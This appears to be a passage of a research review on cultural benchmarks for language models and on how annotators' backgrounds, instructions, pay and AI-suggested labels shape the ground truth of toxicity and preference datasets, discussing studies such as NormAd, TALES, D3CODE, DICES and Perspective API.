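These counts are rough because they rest on the researchers' own reading of a hand-picked set, and the marks don't always match the text. The text criticises BBQ, a stereotype test, for missing context, but the table doesn't mark it for that. The table also doesn't mark NormAd, a test of everyday etiquette in 75 countries, for treating countries as cultures. Even so, the faults are easy to find in newer work. XL-SafetyBench has one language and two native speakers for each country, including India, and all of its annotators have a university degree.

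An audit of NormAd shows how missing context can change what a score measures. Each NormAd item describes an action and asks whether it is acceptable, with the options "yes", "no" and "neither". The model is also given either a specific rule of etiquette, a country and a general value, or only the name of a country. In *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including recent ones from OpenAI and Google. Average accuracy was 78% with the rule and 55% with only the country, a gap that looks like ignorance about the countries.

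Much of the drop instead comes from the 797 of 2,615 stories whose correct answer is "neither" because NormAd paired them with a rule from a different part of the world. A model given only a country name isn't shown the rule, so it can't tell that the rule is irrelevant. On these stories, the share of correct answers fell from 47% to 5%. Singh, Pathak and colleagues then asked the models separately whether the rule applied and whether the action was acceptable. With only the country name, the models did little better than chance on the first question but well above chance on the second.

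AlKhamissi and colleagues propose six changes. Social scientists would help lead a project from the start, and people from the culture would help design it. Nationality would count as one part of a person's identity, along with others such as migration and local ties. Annotators could explain themselves and dissent, and the finished dataset would record where they disagreed. Finally, designers would use all four framings together.

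Recording disagreement is probably the hardest of these to combine with a score. Sijan and colleagues rewrote or removed items that annotators found culturally contentious, and Choi and colleagues dropped any candidate that either annotator judged invalid. Both teams had good reason, since scoring requires a reference answer. But a test built this way can't show how a model handles a custom that Bangladeshis disagree about.

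Sijan and colleagues took a modest step towards this repair by accepting a second pronoun. Of the six models whose probabilities they could examine, five typically put almost all the probability on one pronoun, even where the annotators had accepted two. A test that accepted only one answer would not have shown this.

### Culture outside the cultural tests

Oh and colleagues argue more broadly that every choice in an evaluation can carry cultural assumptions, even in tests that nobody thinks of as cultural. They divide these choices into what to test, in what circumstances to test it and how to score it.

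What a test leaves out depends first on which task researchers choose. Language researchers have often tested whether a model can tell a favourable beer review from an unfavourable one, a skill of little use where alcohol is illegal. They seldom test how well a model polishes English written by a non-native speaker, although millions of people need that help.

Scoring depends on culture too. In one study that Oh and colleagues cite, Chinese and Japanese raters preferred the middle of a satisfaction scale, while Americans readily gave high marks. A company that collected ratings in Tokyo and Chicago could therefore conclude that its assistant worked better in Chicago even if users in both cities were equally satisfied. A test that checks only whether the information is correct would also miss phrasing that doesn't suit the circumstances. For example, beginning a reply with the Korean for "Good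 question!" is grammatical, but it follows English conversational habits and sounds awkward in Korean.

If Oh and colleagues are right, adding a cultural benchmark to a set of general ones doesn't make the general ones neutral. In this form, their argument is only that any choice may matter, which is easy to accept but doesn't much help an evaluator with a limited budget decide which choices to check first. Since Global MMLU found few culturally sensitive questions in science and mathematics, it seems better to start with email and customer service than with algebra.

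Oh and colleagues want evaluators to look for "unknown unknowns", needs and norms that outsiders don't know they are missing. They favour designing tests with the people concerned, partly because evaluators can't find these needs and norms by refining an existing list of questions.

### What a crude test can still find

Even if most of these criticisms are right, a crude cultural benchmark can still reveal large failures that would otherwise go unnoticed. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), human graders scored models' open-ended answers about the culture of the Igbo, a people of south-eastern Nigeria. The best model, a version of Gemini, averaged about 0.53 on the two measures of cultural knowledge, each scored from 0 to 2. A middle group of models averaged between 0.06 and 0.10, and earned most of their points on other measures, for readable language and for answers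 that suited the situation. A reader who didn't know the culture could easily have mistaken those answers for good ones.

That evaluation used only 59 questions, and a larger or more varied panel of graders would no doubt have changed the scores, but it could hardly have turned scores so close to zero into good ones. The finding of excessive politeness in Bangla is similarly convincing, because the pattern appeared in most of the twelve models and nearly always in the same direction.

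High scores on tests of cultural knowledge deserve less trust. In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) had six models write 540 stories set in particular Indian towns, cities and villages, in English and 13 Indian languages. They asked 108 people from 71 of those places to mark whatever misrepresented their culture. The annotators found misrepresentations in 88% of the stories, with an average of 5.4 per story.

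Bhagat and colleagues turned these problems into questions. In one story, for example, *pakhala*, a dish of fermented rice, was served at a wedding feast in Odisha. The annotator objected that people don't usually serve it at weddings, and the resulting question was which of three Odia dishes would be out of place at one. The models answered 77% of the English questions correctly and 60% of those in Indian languages. Most did about as well on questions drawn from stories they had written themselves, so they had often made mistakes in a story even though they could answer the related question correctly.

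The 88% figure overstates the cultural part of the problem, because the annotators also marked spelling mistakes, clichés and breaks in logic. English stories averaged only 0.8 outright cultural inaccuracies each. Nobody marked stories by human authors for comparison, though people also make mistakes about other cultures. The 77% figure overstates what models know, because more than two-fifths of the English questions were multiple-choice or true/false, and a model could guess some of those. These weaknesses cast more doubt on the size of the gap between knowing about a culture and using that knowledge than on whether the gap exists. Choi and colleagues found a similar gap with a different method in ten countries.

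Counting mistakes can favor a model that avoids them by leaving out cultural details. Llama 3.3 made the fewest mistakes, 3.5 per story, but included only about 46 culturally specific details per story. Gemini 2.5 Pro made 3.9 mistakes per story and included 87 such details. The annotators found Gemini's stories easier to relate to, rating them 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for Llama's.

### Do cultural scores predict anything for local users?

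No study appears to link a model's score on a cultural benchmark to outcomes for the people it is supposed to represent, such as whether they complete a task, avoid giving offence or get better advice. AlKhamissi and colleagues treat the effects of better cultural benchmarks, and of their own repairs, in real use as an open question.

The closest evidence concerns people's opinions of models. In the TALES study, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on the English knowledge questions and wrote the stories that annotators found most relatable, while Aya 32B scored lowest and wrote the ones they found least relatable. This is encouraging, but the study compared only six models, and a stronger model is likely to be better at both answering questions and writing stories. For individual stories, the number of mistakes was only weakly correlated with the rating (−0.27).

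*The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* shows why a correlation between cultural benchmark scores and users' votes is hard to interpret. Chinese-language users' votes correlated more strongly with scores on MGSM, a set of translated school mathematics problems (0.86), than with scores on CMMLU, a locally written exam (0.68). Models that are good at mathematics tend to be good at most things, which is probably why MGSM predicts the votes, and a cultural benchmark could predict them for the same reason. To show that cultural knowledge itself helps, researchers would have to compare models with similar general ability but different knowledge of the place.

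*Whose Facts Count?* (2026) argues that general rankings, such as those on SimpleQA (a test of factual questions) and Chatbot Arena, are a poor basis for buying AI systems for communities whose knowledge they don't cover. That is a good reason to distrust general rankings, but it doesn't show that buyers would choose better systems by using a cultural benchmark instead. A clinic in Dhaka could reasonably reject a model that addresses children with a pronoun meant for senior officials. But if two models both choose the right pronoun, the clinic can't tell from their BanglaSocialBench scores which one its patients will understand.

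## Who labels the data and how much their background matters

Makers of cultural tests choose annotators based on where they come from, but projects that label comments for toxicity have usually hired whoever was available on a crowdsourcing platform. If other people would have labeled the comments differently, a high score on a toxicity benchmark partly means that the system agrees with the particular workers who were hired.

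Researchers have studied how annotators' backgrounds affect their labels by asking people of different races, politics, ages and countries to label the same text. They usually find that the groups' labels differ on average. It is harder to say how much this should worry someone who relies on the labels, because people within a group also disagree, often a great deal.

### Beliefs, race and dialect

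In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 American crowdworkers how offensive and how racist they found 15 short social media posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five contained swear words but didn't attack anyone, and five were in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans but not limited to them. The workers then answered questions about their politics and beliefs, some from an established questionnaire on racial attitudes.

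Workers' beliefs predicted their ratings of the prejudiced posts better than their race did. Workers who scored higher for racist beliefs rated these posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57, or about a third of the variation between workers. More conservative workers also rated them as less racist, with a correlation of −0.44. Black workers rated the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, compared with 3.59 for white workers, and the two groups' ratings of racism did not differ significantly.

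The −0.57 correlation is somewhat less impressive than it looks. The questionnaire partly measures whether someone denies that racial inequality exists, and one of the posts claims that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal". A worker who agrees with that post will probably score high on the questionnaire and is unlikely to call the post racist, so the two measurements overlap. The correlation also uses each worker's average over five posts, and a single label would be harder to predict.

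White and Black workers did not differ significantly in how offensive they found posts in African American English. This is surprising because earlier research had found that toxicity classifiers wrongly flag text in the dialect, and an obvious explanation would be that white annotators misread it. However, only about 80 of the workers were Black, so the study could have missed a small difference between the two groups. Racist beliefs were only weakly related to seeing racism in the posts, with a correlation of 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation.

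In a second study, 173 workers rated 571 posts from existing toxicity datasets. Here conservative workers did rate posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist, though many of these posts also contained swear words or slurs. The link between conservatism and rating a post as racist was more than twice as strong for posts with a reclaimed racial slur, a word whose meaning depends on who says it to whom.

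Hiring more Black annotators may therefore not be enough to stop a benchmark from treating the dialect as toxic. Sap and colleagues suggest recruiting people who speak it, or who know that its vocabulary isn't inherently toxic. This fits their results better than a racial quota, because it selects for knowledge of the dialect.

### Posts about the rater's own group

An annotator's background may matter more when a post is about people like them. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) used 6,822 machine-written posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Asian people. For each post, three members of the group it was about and three outsiders rated how toxic it would be to that group. The 828 annotators all lived in the United States.

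Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members did, but rated posts about Asian people as less toxic. When the two disagreed on posts about Latinos, Mexicans and Muslims, outsiders gave the higher rating about as often as members did. A benchmark maker therefore couldn't correct outsiders' labels by raising or lowering all of them.

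Some of the 27.5% is ordinary disagreement between annotators. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.30 and 0.47 depending on the group, and each verdict came from three people, so two panels of three Muslims would also have disagreed about some of the posts. Subtracting that rate of disagreement leaves the effect of group membership, which is probably not zero, since chance wouldn't make outsiders consistently harsher about some groups and more lenient about others.

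Suvarna and colleagues also trained a small language model on each set of labels and checked how often it matched the members' verdicts. It matched 75.2% of them when trained on members' labels, 72.3% when trained on outsiders' labels and 74.9% when trained on the majority label of all six raters. On the 669 test posts, training on members' labels produced about 19 more matches than training on outsiders' labels, but only two more than training on the majority label. A company that already hires a mixed panel would gain little by discarding the outsiders' labels.

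Outsiders have to guess how a post would affect someone else, and people may tend to guess high. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people of varied age, gender and ethnicity how harmful they found each of a set of AI-generated images and how harmful others would find it. Participants consistently expected more harm to others than they reported for themselves, and the gap varied between demographic groups. This could help explain the outsiders' high ratings for posts about women, though not their low ratings for posts about Asian people.

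### The same comments in 21 countries

For *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), the largest of these datasets, 4,309 people in 21 countries rated comments in English from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Each person rated 40 comments, including some harmless ones meant to catch inattentive raters, and then filled in a questionnaire about moral values. Each of the 4,554 comments received at least three ratings from each of eight world regions.

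The earlier *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) found significant differences in offensiveness ratings between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average rating was 1.19 in the Arab countries and 1.13 in Latin America, against 0.80 in Oceania and in the region around China. The differences remained after the researchers controlled for age, gender and social status. They were smaller, but still present, among the half of participants who received a definition of extremely offensive language.

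But region explained only 0.7% of the variation in ratings and country another 2.9%, while differences between individuals explained 39.5%. Part of this must come from how people use a rating scale, since one person's "extremely offensive" can be another's "quite offensive". Another part comes from moral values. People who cared more about protecting others from harm than most in their country did gave higher ratings, but an extra point on the five-point measure of this value went with a rise of only 0.14 in the rating.

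The study may misjudge how much countries differ. All the participants reported fluent English, which makes those from Brazil or Vietnam unusual in their own countries. The Chinese ratings were exceptionally low, and Davani and colleagues suspect this may partly be due to the particular people they recruited there, a larger share of whom were aged 30–50 than in the other countries.

Agreement within each region was also very low, between 0.09 and 0.14, where 0 is chance level. Agreement would be higher for ordinary comments, because the researchers chose half of the study's comments mainly from those that earlier annotators had disagreed on.

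An average over thousands of comments can hide large differences on a few. Regions disagreed most about comments that mention a religion, sexual orientation or gender identity. One comment blamed feminism for transgender students taking part in athletics. Most raters in North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab countries found it offensive, while most in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa, India and the region around China did not. A benchmark maker who hired only in Western Europe would have recorded the opposite label from one who hired only in North America. With perhaps three raters per region, some reversals like this will be due to chance, and Davani and colleagues picked this example for its high disagreement.

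### Why a group average says little about one person

Suppose 1,000 people in each of two countries judge the same comment, and 550 in the first country call it offensive, compared with 450 in the second. The majority verdicts are opposite, and a gap this large is very unlikely to be chance. Someone guessing each person's answer from their country alone would do best to guess "offensive" for everyone in the first country and "not offensive" for everyone in the second. They would be right about 1,100 of the 2,000 people, or 55%, compared with about 50% from tossing a coin. Country explains 1% of the variation in the answers.

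Inferring what an individual thinks from the average of their group is called the ecological fallacy. But it is also a mistake to dismiss group differences because they explain little of the variation. In this example, a difference that explained 1% of the variation was enough to reverse the ground truth, because opinion in both countries was close to evenly split. If 90% of people in one country and 80% in the other had called the comment offensive, the majority label would have been the same in both.

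In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether demographics help a model predict individual annotators' labels. Their data came from 5,002 Americans, who each labelled about 22 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. The basic model learned each person's habits from their own labels. A second model added a component shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education level or sexual orientation. For a third, the researchers assigned people to groups at random, to check whether the extra component helped for reasons unrelated to demographics.

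The demographic information made no significant difference for any group. On a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100, the basic model scored 62.2 for women, the demographic model 62.3 and the shuffled one 62.4. For men, the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6.

This is good evidence against the simple idea that women label one way and men another. Demographics could still help predict a stranger's labels, because the basic model had already seen many of each person's labels. Once a model has seen how someone judged a dozen or more comments, their gender adds little. Orlikowski and colleagues make a similar point, and they warn that their results may not hold outside the United States or for posts that target the groups being compared. They did not test race or political views, which mattered in the study by Sap and colleagues.

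Later work on the same collection of comments had a more favourable result. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, built a model that uses different internal components for annotators with different demographics. It predicted toxicity ratings better than several other models for every demographic group. Many of the annotators were new to the model, with only a 40% overlap between the people in the training and test sets, so demographics had more to contribute. That may explain why the result differs from Orlikowski and colleagues'. But the other models also differed from this one in design, and Orlikowski and colleagues' shuffled groups were a stricter check on whether demographics were responsible.

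Xu and colleagues found only a weak demographic signal in DICES-350, a dataset designed to reveal one. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people in the United States to fill twelve combinations of three age bands and four ethnic groups. Each person judged the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into a harmful reply. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104.

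Everyone rated the same conversations, so a difference between groups can't come from one group having seen worse material. This makes the weak signal informative. Xu and colleagues attribute it to the complexity of judging harm, which is plausible but untested. However, spreading 104 people over twelve combinations leaves fewer than nine in each on average, too few to reveal a modest difference between, say, young Latino and young Asian raters.

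Judges differed in expertise as well as demographics. The crowd's majority verdict conflicted with a safety expert's on 34% of the conversations, and in most of these the expert saw a danger that the crowd did not. The experts came from the team that writes the safety guidelines, so they may have been applying rules that the crowd didn't know. Even so, the choice between experts and crowdworkers as the source of ground truth changes about a third of the labels.

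Other studies also find weak demographic effects. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports an association of 0.17, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), between annotators' political ideology and their use of the label "hate speech" for posts about American elections. Only 34 workers took part, so a few unusual ones could have produced much of this association. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which age, gender, income, politics and similar attributes explained a limited part of the variation between annotators.

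Asking annotators about their attitudes works better, within limits. In *Who and What?* (2026), only two annotator characteristics predicted toxicity ratings in all three portions of the data: whether annotators were fine with seeing the post and whether they wanted it removed. Wanting a post removed is close to judging it toxic, so these answers predict the label but do little to explain it. Sap and colleagues' broader questions about free speech and the harm of hate speech are more useful to benchmark makers, who can ask them before labeling begins.

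### Whose judgements do datasets and models match?

Dataset makers often don't publish who their annotators were. Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *NLPositionality*, worked around this by collecting new judgements and checking which groups agreed with the existing labels. They recruited 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries through LabintheWild, a website where people take part in experiments to learn about themselves. The volunteers judged 300 descriptions of behaviour from a social norms dataset and 300 statements from a hate speech dataset.

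For social norms, the judgments of volunteers who grew up in English-speaking countries correlated at 0.76 with the original labels, compared with 0.54 for those from African and Islamic countries and 0.45 for those from Latin America. For hate speech, the correlation was 0.70 for native English speakers and 0.46 for everyone else. Santy and colleagues conclude that datasets and models most closely match the judgments of Western, white, college-educated and younger people.

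The method exaggerates some of these gaps. For each item, the researchers averaged each group's ratings and compared the average with the dataset's label. People from English-speaking countries gave 8,289 ratings of the 300 social norms, about 28 per item, while Latin Americans gave 281, fewer than one per item. An average of 28 ratings contains much less random error than a single rating, so it would correlate better with the labels even if the two groups held identical views.

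The number of ratings doesn't fully explain the differences in correlation, though. People from East Asian and other countries that the researchers class as Confucian gave only 528 ratings but reached a correlation of 0.75, nearly the same as the English-speaking group. People from Catholic Europe gave 452 ratings and reached 0.64. The similar results for the Confucian and English-speaking groups also show that "Western" is too simple a description of whom the dataset matches.

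Several studies have compared scores from Perspective API, the comment-scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, with the judgments of different groups of people, and their results are hard to reconcile. In a part of their work they call a pilot, Sap and colleagues found that its scores for posts in African American English were slightly closer to white workers' racism ratings than to Black workers', though the difference was not statistically significant. In Santy and colleagues' data on hate speech, white volunteers agreed with Perspective less than any other ethnic group did. Davani and colleagues found that its scores matched majority opinion best in Latin America and the Arab countries and worst in Oceania and the region around China.

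These studies used different posts and asked about different things (racism, hate speech and offensiveness), so their results needn't agree. Together, they show that Perspective doesn't simply reproduce the views of white Americans. Davani and colleagues suggest that its closeness to Latin American opinion reflects the large share of crowdworkers who live in poorer countries. Nobody outside the company can easily check this, because, as *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports, the demographics of the service's annotators went undocumented.

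### How the labels reach a working product

Perspective grew out of the same collaboration with Wikipedia's parent organisation that produced Wulczyn and colleagues' dataset of personal attacks. It was trained on comments labelled by crowdworkers, and publishers use its scores to decide which new comments to hide or send to a moderator. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, including some from the comment sections of the *New York Times*.

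Researchers also used Perspective to develop language models. In a review of 241 papers, Hartmann and colleagues found 29 that used it to remove toxic text from training data and 61 that used it to evaluate models.

When the same tool does both jobs, an annotator's misreading can become invisible. Suppose that annotators often mark a harmless dialect expression as toxic, so Perspective learns to give it a high score:

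1. A developer uses Perspective to clean the training text, which removes many sentences containing the expression.
2. The new language model sees less of the dialect and seldom writes in it.
3. An evaluator uses Perspective to grade the model's output and finds little toxicity.
4. The developer takes the good grade as evidence that the cleaning worked.

Hartmann and colleagues argue that such arrangements reward errors. The mechanism is convincing, but the steps above only illustrate it. The size of the effect would depend on how often annotators make the mistake and how strictly the developer filters.

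Changes to the classifier can matter as much as the people who labelled its data. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers used a later version of Perspective to rescore a collection of prompts for testing language models, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%, and the ranking of 37 models on a well-known toxicity test changed. Jigsaw had retrained the service without giving users a way to keep the old version. Anyone comparing toxicity scores from different years would have to rule out a change in the classifier before attributing a difference to the language models.

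Perspective's last day of service will be 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The announcement says there is less demand for a standalone product of this kind and offers no help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues are releasing Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that researchers can continue to study it. Language models trained on text that Perspective filtered will keep the effects of that filtering after it closes.

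Some general-purpose language models do the same job better. On Suvarna and colleagues' test, Perspective agreed with members of the targeted groups on 58.6% of posts, while OpenAI's o4-mini, a model from 2025, agreed on 69.7%. About 40% of the posts in the full dataset were toxic, so a program that labeled every post harmless would have scored about 60%. o4-mini's agreement ranged from 58.8% for posts about Latinos to 74.6% for posts about Black people, so anyone switching to a newer system would still need to check each group separately.

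### Would different voters choose a different model?

Developers also collect data on which of several answers people prefer, and use it to train language models. Chatbot Arena uses such preference data to rank models. The ranking has no ground truth other than the voters' taste, so it seems especially likely to depend on who votes.

Whether the choice of voters decides which model wins depends on how close the contest is. Suppose younger voters prefer model A to model B 55% of the time and older voters prefer it 45% of the time. If 70% of the voters are young, A wins with 52% of the votes. If 30% are young, A gets 48% and loses. But if younger voters prefer A 65% of the time and older voters 55%, A wins with any mix of ages, even though the gap between the groups is still ten points.

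PRISM, a 2024 project by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, collected ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries who had talked with 21 language models. The models' ranks shifted depending on who was in the sample. Many of the conversations were about values or controversial subjects, on which people are likely to disagree, so the shifts might be smaller for requests such as fixing a spreadsheet. The 21 models are also long out of date, so their ranks no longer help anyone choose a model.

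Santy and colleagues' figures allow a similar comparison of four systems that detect hate speech. Rewire, a commercial tool, correlated best with the judgements of volunteers who had grown up in English-speaking countries, at 0.58, against 0.41 for GPT-4 and 0.33 for Perspective. Among those from Protestant Europe, GPT-4 came first with 0.34 and Rewire last with 0.23. The European figures rest on 387 ratings and none is statistically significant, so the reversal may be due to chance. When the researchers grouped the volunteers by education instead, Rewire came first at all six levels, from people who had not reached high school to those with doctorates.

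## How instructions, pay and machine help shape the labels

Two projects that hire similar annotators can still get different labels if only one gives them a detailed rulebook or pays them by the item. A benchmark's ground truth depends on how its makers organised the work as well as on who did it. Instructions are the easiest factor to test, since a researcher can give different instructions to similar annotators and compare the labels.

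### Personal opinion or a rulebook

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20. Each group received different instructions for labelling the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. The table gives each group's average agreement and Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance much as Krippendorff's alpha does.

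| Question | Further instructions | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Only the detailed guidelines increased agreement. Annotators who were asked about "criteria" and given a short definition agreed no more than those asked for a personal opinion, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues conclude that annotators with few instructions tend to apply their own views, even when the question sounds as if it has an official answer.

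The experiment was small, but a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. High agreement still doesn't show that the group with the guidelines labeled the posts correctly.

Röttger and colleagues call the first approach descriptive and the last one prescriptive. Descriptive labelling suits a researcher studying how opinions vary, while prescriptive labelling suits a company that has to apply one policy consistently. The forum with the comment filter might need both. To enforce its written rules, it needs labels from people who have studied them, but it should ask newcomers what they think if it wants to learn which comments drive them away.

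Most datasets have done neither, according to Röttger and colleagues. Their labels mix different people's opinions without following any one rule, and each item usually has too few labels to serve as a survey of opinion.

Both approaches take a lot of work to do properly. A descriptive project may need dozens or even hundreds of people per item, and it can't treat low agreement as a sign of poor work. In a prescriptive project, disagreement is useful because it shows that an annotator has misapplied a rule or that the rule is unclear. But someone has to write the rules, and annotators have to learn them. The guidelines for Facebook's moderators, which a whistleblower shared in 2021, ran to 300 pages. Rules also leave gaps, which annotators fill with their own judgement.

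A label alone doesn't show which rule the annotator applied. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes recording the rule for every item, and mentions only one earlier project, on antisemitism, that required this. With such a record, a moderator could tell whether a strange label came from a badly written rule or from an annotator who read a good rule carelessly.

### Hiring, checking and paying annotators

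Requesters state what they want in a rulebook, but they can also push annotators towards it less openly through hiring criteria, quality checks and pay. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on these arrangements from seven conferences on AI, language processing, human–computer interaction and AI ethics. They narrowed 30,897 papers published between 2020 and 2025 to 346 by keyword search and then by reading, and three researchers grouped those by theme. The team concludes that projects manufacture ground truth through their choices, and usually treat disagreement between annotators as an error to remove.

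Recruitment is the earliest of these choices. According to Munir and colleagues, projects often select workers for their past accuracy, speed and how rarely they disagree with others. Workers who have often given unexpected answers then get less work, and those who remain have shown they can give the answers requesters expect.

Quality checks continue to filter annotators after work begins. Suppose a platform mixes ten test questions into the work and drops anyone who gets fewer than seven right. If all ten questions were borderline, a careful worker whose idea of rudeness differs from the answer key on 40% of borderline comments would fail about 62% of the time. If all ten were clear-cut, the same worker would almost certainly pass. A project can therefore catch careless workers without excluding dissenters if it tests people only on clear-cut questions.

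Workers who know about the checks may also change their answers to pass them. Munir and colleagues use the term "performative alignment" for when workers set aside their own judgement and guess what the requester wants because they fear not being paid. The researchers cite studies of annotators' working lives, including one about low-income women.

Piece rates, which pay a fixed sum per item, add pressure to answer quickly. At ten cents a comment, a worker earns $18 an hour by spending 20 seconds on each one, but only $6 by spending a minute. A worker in a hurry has little reason to look up an unfamiliar expression or consider how a remark would sound to someone else. Munir and colleagues argue that such workers give safe, generic answers.

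### How strong the review's evidence is

The studies behind the review often measured something narrower than the conclusion that Munir and colleagues draw from them.

| What the studies measured | What Munir and colleagues infer |
|---|---|
| Unpaid chores, such as searching for tasks, take up 33% of crowdworkers' time | Payment by the hour would encourage more careful labels and protect minority views |
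| About 60% of potential workers in emerging economies have only a smartphone, on which most labelling tasks are unusable | Platforms silence the people whom datasets most need |
| 42% of experiments dropped small demographic groups while preparing data | Researchers remove marginalised people in the name of data quality |
| Volunteers with direct experience of a subject labelled it more accurately than paid crowdworkers | Projects should define expertise by experience instead of credentials |

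These inferences are plausible. The one about smartphones follows fairly directly from the measurement, but the one about pay needs more evidence, because a study of how workers spend their time can't show whether they would have labelled the same comments differently for an hourly wage. A researcher could test this by randomly assigning workers to hourly pay or piece rates and comparing their labels on borderline items.

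Accounts of workers guessing what a requester wants are good evidence that some people do this, but they can't show how many labels change as a result, and the review doesn't combine its sources into an estimate. At least one citation also looks misplaced. Munir and colleagues cite a paper on algorithmic discrimination, among other sources, for the claim that volunteers are often more accurate than paid workers.

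The selection of papers also affects the review's findings. More than half of the 346 papers came from two conferences on human–computer interaction, where researchers often study working conditions. Only 18 came from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that supplied over half of the original records but was subject to a stricter keyword filter. Munir and colleagues left out journals and practitioners' reports, and acknowledge that this under-represents community-led work. About 73% of the papers focused on rich, mostly Western countries and 10% on poorer ones, so the review has the same geographical imbalance it criticises in datasets.

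### Approving a machine's suggestion

Munir and colleagues also describe a shift from writing labels to approving or correcting labels that a model suggests. Annotators who see a plausible suggestion may stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the effect with 410 crowdworkers. In the main part of their experiment, workers read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination and chose the themes that applied, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt without help, while other groups of five saw themes that GPT-4 had suggested.

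Without the suggestions, a majority of annotators chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked. With them, the figure was between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen displayed the suggestions.

The suggestions also raised GPT-4's score. Schroeder and colleagues scored its labels with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions.

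Conclusions about the speakers also differed. Unaided annotators found four excerpts in which someone said they had based their vaccination decision on data, while annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19. A health department could have drawn quite different lessons from the two sets of labels.

The experiment doesn't show whether the suggestions misled people or helped them notice themes they would have missed. Unaided annotators often disagreed with one another, so their majority verdict is an unreliable standard. The workers who saw suggestions also did no worse on test questions. But Schroeder and colleagues had chosen test questions on which at least 13 of 15 people had agreed in a trial, so passing them shows a basic grasp of the task but is weak evidence of how well workers make judgement calls. Experts or members of the community might resist the suggestions more than crowdworkers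 did.

People also accept wrong suggestions about facts. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 American crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. Workers caught 82% of the figures with mistyped digits but only 31% of those that broke the rules for what to count.

The experiment also tested whether extra work discourages corrections. Some workers only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to type in the right one. Those who had to type rejected fewer suggestions, including fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy didn't suffer. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference, though it was worth only £0.75.

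Beck and colleagues found that workers who were sceptical of AI checked its figures more accurately. This may not hold for better systems, because four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, which favoured suspicion. A worker who rejected every figure would have been right 57% of the time, compared with an average of about 67%. The sceptics also rejected more correct figures, so they could be the less accurate group when checking a system that is right 95% of the time.

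### Estimating what a group thinks

Munir and colleagues object that replacing human annotators with an LLM judge narrows the range of views in the data. Annotators in different places disagree partly because their lives differ, and this variation is lost when one model labels everyone's data, because all the labels reflect the same outlook. Developers may then train new models on those labels and pass that outlook on.

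The evidence they cite is more limited than this prediction. It includes findings that automated evaluations favour the perspective of decision-makers over that of the people harmed, and that models underestimate insults to disabled people that members of the community recognise. Both are good reasons to distrust model ratings on those subjects, but neither shows that the range of opinion across whole datasets has narrowed.

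*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more favourable view of models with a different task, in which models and people estimated what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. The correct answers came from separate American crowdworkers in each group, who had given their own opinions of the same 120 comments. For all three groups, a single estimate from a GPT model was closer to the true percentage than a single person's estimate. For women, the model's estimate was about as accurate as averaging the opinions of three to five women.

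This seems surprising until one considers how little a few opinions reveal about a group. Suppose 60% of women find a comment toxic. One woman's answer puts the figure at either 0% or 100%, so it is wrong by 60 or 40 points even though she has reported her own view perfectly. The average of four women's answers is still typically off by about 24 points. More generally, a model's estimate beats the opinion of one randomly chosen member of the group when:

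(model's average error)² + variance of the model's estimates < variance of opinion within the group

Matching three to five people is therefore a low bar for accuracy, but it is still useful because many benchmarks have only three to five labels per item.

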